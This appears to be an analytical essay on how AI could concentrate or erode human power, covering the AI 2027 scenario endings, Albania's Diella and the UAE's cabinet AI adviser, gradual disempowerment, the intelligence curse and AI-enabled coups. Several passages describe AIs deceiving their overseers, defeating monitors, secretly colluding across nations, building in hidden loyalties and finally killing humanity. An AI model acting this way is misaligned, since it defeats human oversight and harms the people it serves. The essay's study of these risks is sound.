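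In 2029 the two AIs propose ending the arms race by having both countries replace them with a new AI, Consensus-1, whose goal is supposed to be the flourishing of both nations. International monitors watch America and China install it. They can confirm which program a chip is running, but not what the program's goals are. Consensus-1 has inherited the aims of the two AIs that designed it, and it no longer has a rival. In early 2030 it gets permission to build in areas where people live. A few months later it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

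### If the committee slows down

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that had let half a million copies of Agent-4 act almost as one. Researchers isolate several earlier versions and ask each the same questions about its past work, and their answers contradict one another. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English so that people can read its plans. But Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

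To protect OpenBrain's position, the President closes the AI projects of its five main American rivals and sells OpenBrain most of their computing power. The rivals' leaders join an enlarged committee of ten to twenty executives and officials. The full committee must approve any change to the AI's goals, and each member can read the others' conversations with it, so that nobody can secretly use it to plot against the rest.

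By April 2028 a later model, Safer-4, is superintelligent. At a summit in June, some American delegates hear its advice through earpieces, and the Chinese delegates have laptops connected to DeepCent-2. People go through the formalities while the two AIs steer the negotiations. In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 and offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 accepts, and reports the whole conversation to the White House. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a peace treaty that appears to give both countries most of what they want. Both governments approve it and begin replacing their chips with ones that can run only AIs bound by the treaty.

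China's government falls in 2030, in a bloodless coup that the AIs on both sides have planned for years. Countries then join a world government that is plainly under American control. So in both endings, the arrangement of one leading AI per nation lasts only a year or two before the leading AIs strike a deal and a single order replaces it. The arrangement also never covers more than two nations. Russia tries to steal Agent-2 and fails, Europe cannot build a competitive system, and governments in Africa, South America and the Middle East become irrelevant.

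### When approval stops mattering

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Officials give permission, but Agent-5 and later Consensus-1 determine what happens | The Oversight Committee, and voters to the extent that it allows |
| Who can check | Nobody, once Agent-5 has defeated its monitors | Committee members can check one another, but they rely on AIs to check the AI |
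| Who works | People build factories under AI direction; later, leaders and managers go through the motions | People do similar factory work; later, some have makeshift government jobs |
| What ordinary people receive | A luxurious basic income, new medicines and entertainment, until almost everyone dies in 2030 | A generous basic income, new medicines and a superintelligent adviser on their phones, with much greater inequality |

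In the race ending, the factory jobs pay well but leave little room for judgement. An AI uses cameras, phones or augmented-reality glasses to tell each worker exactly how to install each part. The manager of the biscuit shop, who had to carry out the plan rather than make one, had more freedom.

In the race ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues put the last plausible chance for human control in December 2027, when officials could still have switched Agent-5 off if they had wanted to. People keep giving permission for more than two years afterwards, approving the treaty in 2029 and the expansion in 2030, but by then a refusal would achieve nothing because the AIs have the weapons and dominate the government. The most important decision probably came earlier, in October 2027, when the committee chose to trust Agent-4. After that, the committee had to rely on Agent-4 and its successor for much of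 what it knew about them.

In the slowdown ending, people don't lose all their roles on a single date. By April 2028 the researchers cannot follow Safer-4's work, and AIs have written most of the tests of whether it is safe. If the tests are wrong, people will find out too late. People can no longer check Safer-4, but the committee's decisions still matter because Safer-4 happens to be aligned. For example, the committee gives both parties equal access to AI advice, so the presidential election in November is mostly fair.

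China's leaders lose both roles by June. The Americans warn them that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer a set of tests. China runs the tests in data centres whose security DeepCent-2 may already control, and the model passes. The two governments follow much the same procedure when they approve the treaty a month later. The procedure is meaningful in Washington because the American AI has told the truth about the deal.

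Even on the American side, only a few people have the deciding role. Voters still have a role in 2028 because enough committee members want a fair election. *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee later hands control of the AIs to Congress or uses that control to end democracy.

### What has to go right for one AI per nation

Whether a small lead becomes a large one depends above all on how quickly AI improves itself. If algorithmic progress is fifty times faster than normal, a two-month lead equals 100 months of progress at the normal pace, or more than eight years. If it is twice as fast, the same lead equals four months. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the leading AI goes from being the best coder in the world to superintelligence in nine months, between March and December 2027. A competitor nine months behind would be starting that transition just as the leader finished it. But Kokotajlo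 and colleagues think progress in this period could plausibly be up to about five times slower. At that slowest pace, the transition would take nearly four years, and a nine-month lag would be only about a fifth of it.

Fast early progress could also end soon. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that if AI made research 100 times faster, the research would also reach its limits 100 times sooner. If the leader stopped at such a limit, others could catch up within weeks or months. Their scenario works only if new methods keep arriving before the old ones reach their limits.

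The American government also has to remove OpenBrain's competition at home. Before the government acts, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's computing power and other American companies have 50%. In the slowdown ending, the President can close the five largest rivals only because their leaders accept token payments and places in the new organisation instead of suing. A company that expected to overtake OpenBrain would have much less reason to accept this deal.

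Theft, by contrast, keeps a second nation in the race. Without Agent-2, DeepCent might fall too far behind to be worth bargaining with, and America's leading AI could face no equal abroad. If stealing weights were easy for everyone, many countries and perhaps some criminals would have a copy. The scenario therefore requires security weak enough for China to steal the weights once but strong enough to keep Russia out. DeepCent remains slower even with the stolen model because the theft doesn't provide the chips to run it.

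In the slowdown, OpenBrain loses its lead when it shuts Agent-4 down, and by December 2027 the American and Chinese systems are about equally capable. OpenBrain pulls ahead again because it has five times as much computing power. Without that advantage, shutting Agent-4 down might have given China a lasting lead.

One AI per nation thus requires a strong competitor abroad and none at home. *AI 2027* meets these conditions by having China steal a model and, in the slowdown ending, having the President close the other American projects. Both events are plausible, and such details make the scenario easier to imagine, but each additional event it requires makes it less likely. Suppose that fast self-improvement, consolidation at home, a successful theft and a balance between the two countries each had a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones had happened. All four would occur only about 24%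 of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, and other routes could lead to the same arrangement.

### Later dates, more companies and a slower plan

In July 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues pushed their forecast's median date for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half. That November, they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, for instance, had been 2030.

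The early part of the forecast has some support. The scenario has AI doubling the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by about the start of 2027. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace in late 2026, although METR did not attribute all of the increase to AI and the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. We can infer little from this about whether the pace will reach fifty times normal, or whether governments will merge their companies.

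The assumption that one American company would dominate has held up less well. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) starts from the observation that several companies were competing for the lead early that year. In its scenario, OpenBrain enters 2027 only a month ahead of two strong rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. This seems closer to the real situation in late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both releasing leading models.

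Several comparable systems in one country could give officials a second opinion from an AI with a different maker, which they lack in both endings of *AI 2027*. If one AI advised officials to give it control of the army, another might explain what was wrong with the plan. But Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 also had different makers, and they still found it worthwhile to cooperate against the people they advised. Rivalry between AIs would help people only if the AIs gained more by exposing one another than by making a deal.

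Development could also be both slower and less concentrated. CFG, a European think tank, arranges its alternative scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how many organisations control the most advanced systems. In one scenario, a shortage of data halts progress, and by 2027 the important advances are in small, cheap models that people run locally. Models in that scenario still struggle with basic reasoning tasks in 2026, which fits poorly with a year in which Claude, by Anthropic's own measure, came to lead about a quarter of the company's AI research. It is still useful to consider speed and concentration separately, because rapid progress does not by itself determine how many organisations will control the most advanced systems.

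In 2026 Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the team does recommend. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, America and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement and verify that neither is cheating. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people work on alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that under the plan, several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly. Larsen told Axios that the transition should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

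A slower pace would address the failures in *AI 2027*. Researchers would have time to understand each model before it designed the next one, and a government could reverse a bad decision while its own staff still knew how to do the work. With several companies in each country, officials would not have to depend on one system for advice. However, someone would have to set a limit on the pace of AI progress and inspect the data centres to enforce it. Whoever held that job would have considerable power over the world's most valuable technology, so the plan would need a way to check them as well as the AIs.

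## AI given government office in Albania and the United Arab Emirates

Albania and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have each given an AI a government title while people still make the decisions, at least in law. This is the reverse of the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which officials keep their titles after AIs have taken over their decisions. In September 2025 Albania presented a chatbot called Diella as its minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. The UAE made its National Artificial Intelligence System an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. Neither system is anywhere near superintelligence.

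### What Albania's president signed

Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. According to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026), Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, stated that Diella would manage and award all tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts.

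In law, Diella is one of Rama's responsibilities rather than a member of his cabinet. On 12 September President Bajram Begaj signed the decree appointing Rama as prime minister, and Article 2 also made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. Three days later Begaj appointed 16 ministers, and Diella was not one of them, according to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. When journalists asked about the constitution, Begaj avoided calling Diella's role a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. The government nevertheless played parliament a video in which Diella's avatar said,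 "I may not be human, but I am constitutional."

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out these parts of the decrees. They argued that the president had invented a ministerial post and given the prime minister duties with no basis in the constitution or the law. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that the judges saw the disputed passages as instructions to Rama alone, not as general rules that the court could review in the abstract. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the members had not shown that the decrees infringed any of their own powers.

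The government won largely because the court found that the decrees had given Diella no power. The judges called Diella a platform without legal personality that cannot act independently, and said nobody had appointed it to the cabinet. Two of them, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, would have annulled the passages as unconstitutional, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

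The court also set limits for any future system. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and the official who holds that power is responsible for how they use the tool. Institutions must have a clear legal basis for using AI, keep it under human oversight, and be able to suspend it if someone may have tampered with the data. The Wisconsin judges in *State v. Loomis* set similar limits on the use of risk scores in sentencing.

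In a separate case, the actor Anila Bisha is challenging the use of her face for Diella. She had agreed to let the state use her image for the assistant on e-Albania, but argues that this did not cover a minister. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reported in March that she wanted €1 million in compensation. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let Bisha's main claim continue.

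### One tender, from the need to the signature

*Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, an analysis by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, describes how Diella is supposed to handle government purchases. If a ministry wanted to buy 2,000 school desks, Diella would make a recommendation at each stage, and a human procurement expert would review it before it became official.

| Step | Diella's planned part | The person's part | Kind of role |
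|---|---|---|---|
| Choose to buy desks and find the money | None described | The ministry makes the choice | Deciding |
| Describe what the state needs | Help draft the terms of reference | An expert reviews the draft | Checking |
| Set the conditions for bidders and the price limit | Propose both | An expert reviews them | Checking |
| Examine the bids | Verify that documents are complete and valid | An expert reviews the result | Checking |
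| Award the contract | At most, a recommendation | The official with the legal power signs | Deciding, or only signing |

The last row depends on how the official works. She decides if she compares the bids and could choose another company, but if she signs whatever the expert has approved, the decision was made earlier, probably when someone set the conditions for bidders. The experts' role could shrink in the same way. An expert with an afternoon for each tender might check the price limit against last year's contracts, but an expert with five minutes could do little more than confirm that there is one.

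All this describes a plan, and in October 2025 DW found no evidence that Diella made real decisions. The technology specialist Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot". Almost a year later, Pérez reported that its role in tenders was still unclear and that officials had only just drafted the technical specifications. So by Diella's first anniversary as "minister", Rama's claim that it would award every contract had not come true.

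In November 2026 the government used the avatar to present a new model of centralised procurement. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports the video's figures: more than 3 million interactions since January 2025, over 160,000 documents that Diella had helped to issue, and about 20,000 interactions a day with the latest version, Diella 4.0. These figures come from the government and measure Diella's use as a help desk for citizens. On procurement, the government promised in the video only that Diella would contribute to a thorough reform. On the public evidence, people probably still carry out most or all of the steps in the table.

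### A country of cousins

Rama's main argument is about corruption. He told the *New York Times*, in an interview that Ta Nea quotes, that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals, whereas Albania is "a country of cousins" where fully impartial dealings are difficult. He has a point, because an official in a small country may well know a bidder's family, and software that applies the same rule to each bid removes one opportunity for a favour. The software can also record every step for an auditor. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that by September 2026 he was making a broader case at the United Nations, presenting Diella as a way to make services more accessible and the state more accountable.

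The usual reply is that corruption can move to whoever configures the system. Kayser-Bril argues in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that putting such software in charge of procurement "opens the gates to corruption on a new scale". For example, if ten companies bid for the desks and only one has the required turnover of €5 million and three earlier contracts with schools, Diella could correctly reject the other nine, even though the person who wrote the conditions had already picked the winner. An official who does this by hand rigs one tender, but the same conditions in a template that every ministry uses could rig hundreds.

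Defenders of the system can answer that written conditions, unlike most conversations over coffee, leave evidence. An auditor could compare the conditions for desks with those for chairs and ask why they differ. But this check works only if outsiders can see the conditions and who changed them. DW reported that the government had released no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. In *AI in public Procurement*, a policy paper on Albania, Brojka (2026) argues that governments need a legal framework that balances innovation with accountability.

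The worry about configuration became more concrete in December 2025, when anti-corruption prosecutors took action against AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that the agency's director and deputy director were placed under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect them of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders. The prosecutors also allege that suspects in the case used intimidation and violence to make competing companies withdraw their complaints, so that the chosen bidders would win.

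None of this proves that anyone corrupted Diella. 24 Ore's *OCCRP* (2026), an account of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, says the suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development and that no court had yet convicted anyone. Pérez likewise found no sign that Diella had been misused. The case does weaken Rama's argument, because Diella, which has no cousins, still depends on people who do. The alleged method would also have been hard to detect by checking documents, because the paperwork may be in order even when a competitor withdraws a complaint out of fear.

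The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister must answer to citizens, which no algorithm can do. An expert in ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) wants a named person to be legally liable. The Constitutional Court says the official who holds the power remains responsible. That prevents a minister from blaming the machine, but it may put the blame on the wrong person. If AKSHI entered a faulty price limit, the ministry official who signed the contract would answer for a mistake she did not make and might not have been able to see. Rama would be responsible for how the system works, while his own ministries would be among the bodies whose spending it was supposed to keep honest.

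Even a title without power can have political effects. Opposition members protested when the video played in parliament, and the session meant for debating the government's programme ended within minutes. The communications professor Artan Fuga called Diella a distraction because the opposition ended up "debating an avatar" instead of the programme.

### An adviser on every board in the UAE

The UAE gave its system a lesser title than Albania did, but seats on many more bodies. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*, the National Artificial Intelligence System became an advisory member of the cabinet, of the ministerial council that prepares much of the cabinet's business, and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. Its stated job is to support decisions, analyse them in real time and make policy more effective.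 Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government* adds that the rollout followed "successful trials" in the cabinet. That claim seems to rest on the government's word, and there appears to be no public example of the system changing a decision.

An advisory member has no legal power to make decisions. In Bostrom's terms, the system is closest to an oracle, which only answers questions. Its position could still give it a good deal of influence. Even without a vote, a civil servant who sat on every federal board would soon be one of the best-informed people in the country, because each board would want to know what the others were planning. It is unclear whether the AI shares information between boards. If it does, it could spot two agencies building the same database, but it could also give every board the same bad advice.

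AI has a separate role in making laws. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that in April 2025 the UAE approved an AI system for regulation that should speed up law-making by "up to 70 percent". This is a target, not a measured result, and it has at least two possible meanings, since a law that now takes ten months might take three (70% less time) or about six (70% more speed).

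Suppose the ten months consist of four for drafting and six for consultation and review. If AI wrote the draft instantly, six months would remain. To finish in three, the government would also have to halve the time people spend on consultation and review. The case for speed is strong when a law is out of date and everyone agrees how to fix it, but weaker when the delay comes from a hospital explaining why a new rule wouldn't work, because such objections help officials find mistakes.

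A UAE ministry decides whether to propose a new rule on patient records, for example, and AI may help search existing laws and prepare a draft. The ministry then sends the draft to the ministerial council. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council* describes this council as reviewing legislation and making recommendations to the cabinet, so its members act as a check if they can send a bad draft back. The cabinet decides whether to go ahead, with the AI as adviser. For an ordinary federal law, the Federal National Council then debates the bill, the rulers of the seven emirates ratify it, and the president signs it. People make the final decision at every stage. The AI could have the most influence at the beginning, since later readers usually debate what is in the draft and seldom consider the options it left out.

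Whoever configures the UAE's system could therefore shape many decisions without attending any meetings. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority* reports that a new federal authority under Omar Sultan Al Olama now combines those three fields. A single authority can set common security standards and fix a fault everywhere. If it also controls the cabinet's system, which is unclear, someone could slant the system's advice from one place. In Albania, opposition politicians, prosecutors, judges and journalists all examined Diella or the agency behind it within 14 months. The UAE has no political parties and a much less free press, so the lack of a similar scandal there is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

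### How to tell a title from real authority

One way to judge a system's authority is to look at what happens when officials disagree with it. An Albanian ministry could probably ignore Diella's advice on desks without consequence, and a UAE minister can reject the adviser's view because the adviser has no vote. Ministers who rejected a tenth of the adviser's recommendations would clearly be exercising judgement, but if they rejected none, the advice might be excellent or they might have stopped reading it critically. Neither government seems to have published how often officials reject the advice.

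Another way is to ask what would happen if someone switched the system off. Albania's tenders would presumably carry on, and citizens would go back to finding their own forms on e-Albania. The UAE cabinet met for decades without an AI adviser and could do so again. A government might lose a great deal by ignoring a superintelligence, however, so we can't learn much about one from either case. Albania does show that a court can keep legal power with people after a prime minister has called software a minister.

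The UAE's less visible plans could transfer more authority to AI than its cabinet seat does. According to Middle East AI News, the government wants agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little human direction, in half of its sectors and operations within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* reports that ministers have approved the list of federal services for the first phase. If an agent handled a shopkeeper's licence application from the first form to the final approval and no official reviewed the case, the agent would in practice decide whether her shop could open, even though it had no title. Once the staff who handled licences had left, the ministry could not easily switch it off.

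## A state that no longer needs its people

A ministry that replaces its licensing clerks with AI agents loses their knowledge of the job. It also no longer employs people who could strike, leak a document or refuse an improper order. That power gave the government a reason to keep the clerks reasonably content, and taxpayers, soldiers and police officers give it the same reason on a larger scale. AI could end this leverage without any change to the constitution. This might happen gradually, as institutions find cheaper substitutes for people, or quickly, if a few people take command of a nation's AI.

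### Six claims about gradual disempowerment

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AIs scheme to take control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI ever tried to take it. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
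2. People keep these systems useful partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
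5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and in the end perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument rests on the influence people have without trying. A man who buys a coffee each morning gives farmers, shippers and baristas a reason to supply it, and he has the money because an employer wanted his work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour. If AI did the work, he would no longer have wages to spend on coffee, and unless he got money some other way, businesses would have less reason to supply it.

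Kulveit and colleagues concede that this influence is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it. Their argument is hard to test for the same reason, and the closest evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue.

### What people could lose in the economy, culture and the state

Expectations about AI can change an economy before AI can do the work. A student who thinks AI will do the accounts by the time she qualifies may not train as an accountant, and a firm that thinks the same will not pay to teach her. A few years later, good human accountants are scarce, which gives firms another reason to buy the AI. Employers also owe payroll taxes and a minimum wage when they hire a person, and hardly anything comparable when they use a machine.

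People could become richer while this happened. Suppose an economy grew tenfold while consumers' share of spending fell from 70% to 14%. Consumers could buy twice as much as before, but 86% of spending would follow someone else's priorities or a machine's. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and food becomes unaffordable even though the economy is booming.

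Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a competition among ideas and practices that spread from person to person. A practice that weakens the community following it tends to die out with that community. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and now have almost none. Ideas that AIs could create, spread and preserve without people would not face this limit, so an ideology might persist no matter how much it harmed people.

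Their early example is Sydney, an erratic personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading, so Sydney shows only that a pattern can pass from one AI to another through human culture.

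A culture can also flourish while losing its influence. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and wider audiences than their grandparents did, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Human culture as a whole might end up in that position, with people still playing in quartets while AIs produce most of the news, teaching and entertainment that shapes what people believe.

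States have needed people for money, force and administration. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for educated workers and willing soldiers encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. They think this reliance on people also helped South Korea and Taiwan turn from autocracies into democracies after two generations of investment in education.

A strike can put less financial pressure on a government that relies less on taxes from workers. Suppose a government raises £120 billion a year, half of it from taxes on workers. If all of them stopped work for a month, the government would lose £5 billion. If AI companies came to supply 95% of the revenue, the same strike would cost £500 million, and the government could probably wait for it to end. This assumes that the AI companies could keep operating during the strike, which they could not do while they still needed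 people to run power stations and repair machines.

People who lose influence can sometimes regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. For example, a parliament that let an AI set interest rates could take back that job only if the central bank still employed economists who could do it.

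### How one loss speeds the next

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that might let these systems correct one another can also spread harm between them. Voters could elect a government to regulate an economy that had stopped serving people, but an industry can also use its money to influence laws and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

Suppose haulage companies replace their drivers with AI. The drivers' union loses members and has less to spend on campaigns, while the companies that make the driving software have more. A bill to protect the remaining drivers fails, and warehouses and taxi firms then replace their workers too. People can lose power this way without anyone intending it. The hauliers want lower costs, and the politicians who vote against the bill may want cheaper goods for their constituents.

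The government might then support the drivers with money from a tax on AI. They would no longer go hungry, but they would depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because solving the economic problem this way makes it more important that the state keeps serving people's interests.

*Position* (2026) proposes such a tax on tokens, the units of text in which companies measure AI use. It argues that governments must pass the law before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. The timing makes sense, but a later government could keep the tax and cancel the payments. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, is more hopeful about redistribution, which could focus on people who lose their jobs. But it accepts that other kinds of disempowerment need political remedies.

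Slow adoption would give people time to find those remedies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual-disempowerment scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A war, a financial crash or a change in public opinion could halt it for years. An interruption would help most if people used it to change the incentives, since companies would otherwise start replacing staff again when it ended. But if the change takes thirty years, there may never be a day when everyone sees the danger.

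Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the change as it happens, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how complicated laws have become. They also suggest that governments require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and develop AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs, the more companies will try to get around it, and a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind one that doesn't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

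### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) make a narrower argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring them taxes or profits and can threaten their power through votes or revolt. A government builds schools because educated citizens pay more tax. A software company offers free meals because a programmer might otherwise join a competitor. If AI brings in the money instead, these investments stop paying for themselves. Drago and Laine call the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people the intelligence curse.

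The name comes from the resource curse: countries rich in oil or minerals tend to be poorer and worse governed than their resources would suggest. A *rentier state* gets most of its income from selling such resources and little from taxing its people. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If the share of revenue from taxes on AI companies rose towards the Saudi figure, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

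They expect AI to weaken people's position more than oil has. Oil runs out or loses its value, so a sensible king prepares by educating his people and encouraging other industries. An AI economy has no such end date. Oil states also need people to run the wells, guard the palace and staff the ministries, and AI with good robots could do all three jobs.

Oil does not always make people poor, however. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. *Position* lists Oman among countries where most citizens live in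 abject poverty, which is very hard to reconcile with these figures.

Eibl and Hertog argue that Gulf rulers, above all Oman's sultan, spent oil money on welfare because they faced credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a state whose AI could detect most plots and whose drones could defeat an uprising. Oman also shows that people can prosper without gaining influence, since the sultan's subjects received hospitals and schools but not the power to replace him.

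### Does oil harm democracy?

Many oil states are dictatorships, but oil may not be the cause. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before it sold any oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) therefore followed each country over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. After controlling for lasting differences between countries, they found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource wealth grew. They also examined 53 countries that relied on resources and concluded that 45 had either benefited politically or shown no effect.

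Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and agreed with this result only for the years before about 1980. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person until 1918. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies took most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated much better terms. If oil protects dictators by making them less dependent on taxpayers, the effect should appear once they receive the money, which is roughly when Andersen and Ross found it.

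Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. From 1980 to 2002, countries producing less than $100 of oil per person became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries producing at least that much. With a threshold of $500, the rate was five times as high. The effect remained when Andersen and Ross controlled for lasting national differences and for events that affected all countries in the same year.

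They also found that the study of 53 countries was flawed because it had no comparison group. If 53 patients take a drug and most recover, we learn little about the drug until we know how many recover without it. Most of the oil states became somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil made much more progress.

Andersen and Ross have the stronger case for recent decades because the timing fits the explanation. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum helps authoritarian governments last longer. But this evidence is mainly about dictatorships that fail to become democracies and does not show that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. Haber and Menaldo's 2008 draft found no link between resource dependence and the undermining of democracy. Drago and Laine also cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found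 that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

The change around 1980 suggests that it matters who receives the profits from AI. If private companies kept most of them, as the oil companies once did, the state would still need its taxpayers, though it might face companies richer than itself. If the state took over the companies or lived on taxes from them, it would be more like a modern oil state.

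### Norway, pensioners and shareholders

Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Its national fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per inhabitant. Drago and Laine credit Norway's institutions. When the country discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with little corruption and a press that scrutinized the government. Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised the finance ministry, thinks it is hard to judge how far other countries could copy Norway.

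Norway shows that good institutions can handle a windfall, which is encouraging for countries that are already democracies when powerful AI arrives. But it is much weaker evidence about whether those institutions would last if the state could manage without its people, because Norwegians kept their leverage while the oil money came in. About 70% of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and it still needs nurses, teachers and police officers.

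Pensioners are a better test of whether votes can protect people who have little economic leverage. Most of them no longer work and few could fight, yet politicians in rich democracies spend heavily on them and hesitate to offend them. However, pensioners live among workers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and those workers' leverage helps keep elections honest. No country has held elections in which nearly every voter had as little leverage as pensioners do.

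*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more pessimistic about voting. It quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi's observation that American voters were powerless against owners despite universal suffrage, and it calls faith in democratic control of AI a "democracy fallacy". This seems too strong, since voters in many countries have obtained minimum wages, progressive taxes and public ownership of industries. But the owners who lost those fights needed workers, so we cannot learn from history how much votes alone would have achieved.

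People might also keep their property after their labour is no longer needed. A family with shares in an AI company could then live on dividends, though this would not help families without shares. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations afterwards, which suggests that property protects people's income better than their influence.

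### When a few people command the AI

A coup could take away people's influence much faster. In the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country. They think AI that is better than the best human experts at work such as strategy, weapons design and hacking would put even an established democracy at risk.

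Today even a dictator needs soldiers who will fight and clerks who will process his orders, but an AI workforce could be loyal to one leader alone. In one of the report's scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis abroad. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. After a coup, AI workers could keep the economy going during a general strike, and the new ruler could replace even the allies who helped with the coup.

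An AI could also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while working for somebody else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. If AIs did all the company's research, the executive could order them to build that loyalty into the next model without any employee knowing. Each model could pass it to its successor until the armed forces bought one. Davidson and colleagues think this would be very difficult at present. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but the deception is basic and easy to discover.

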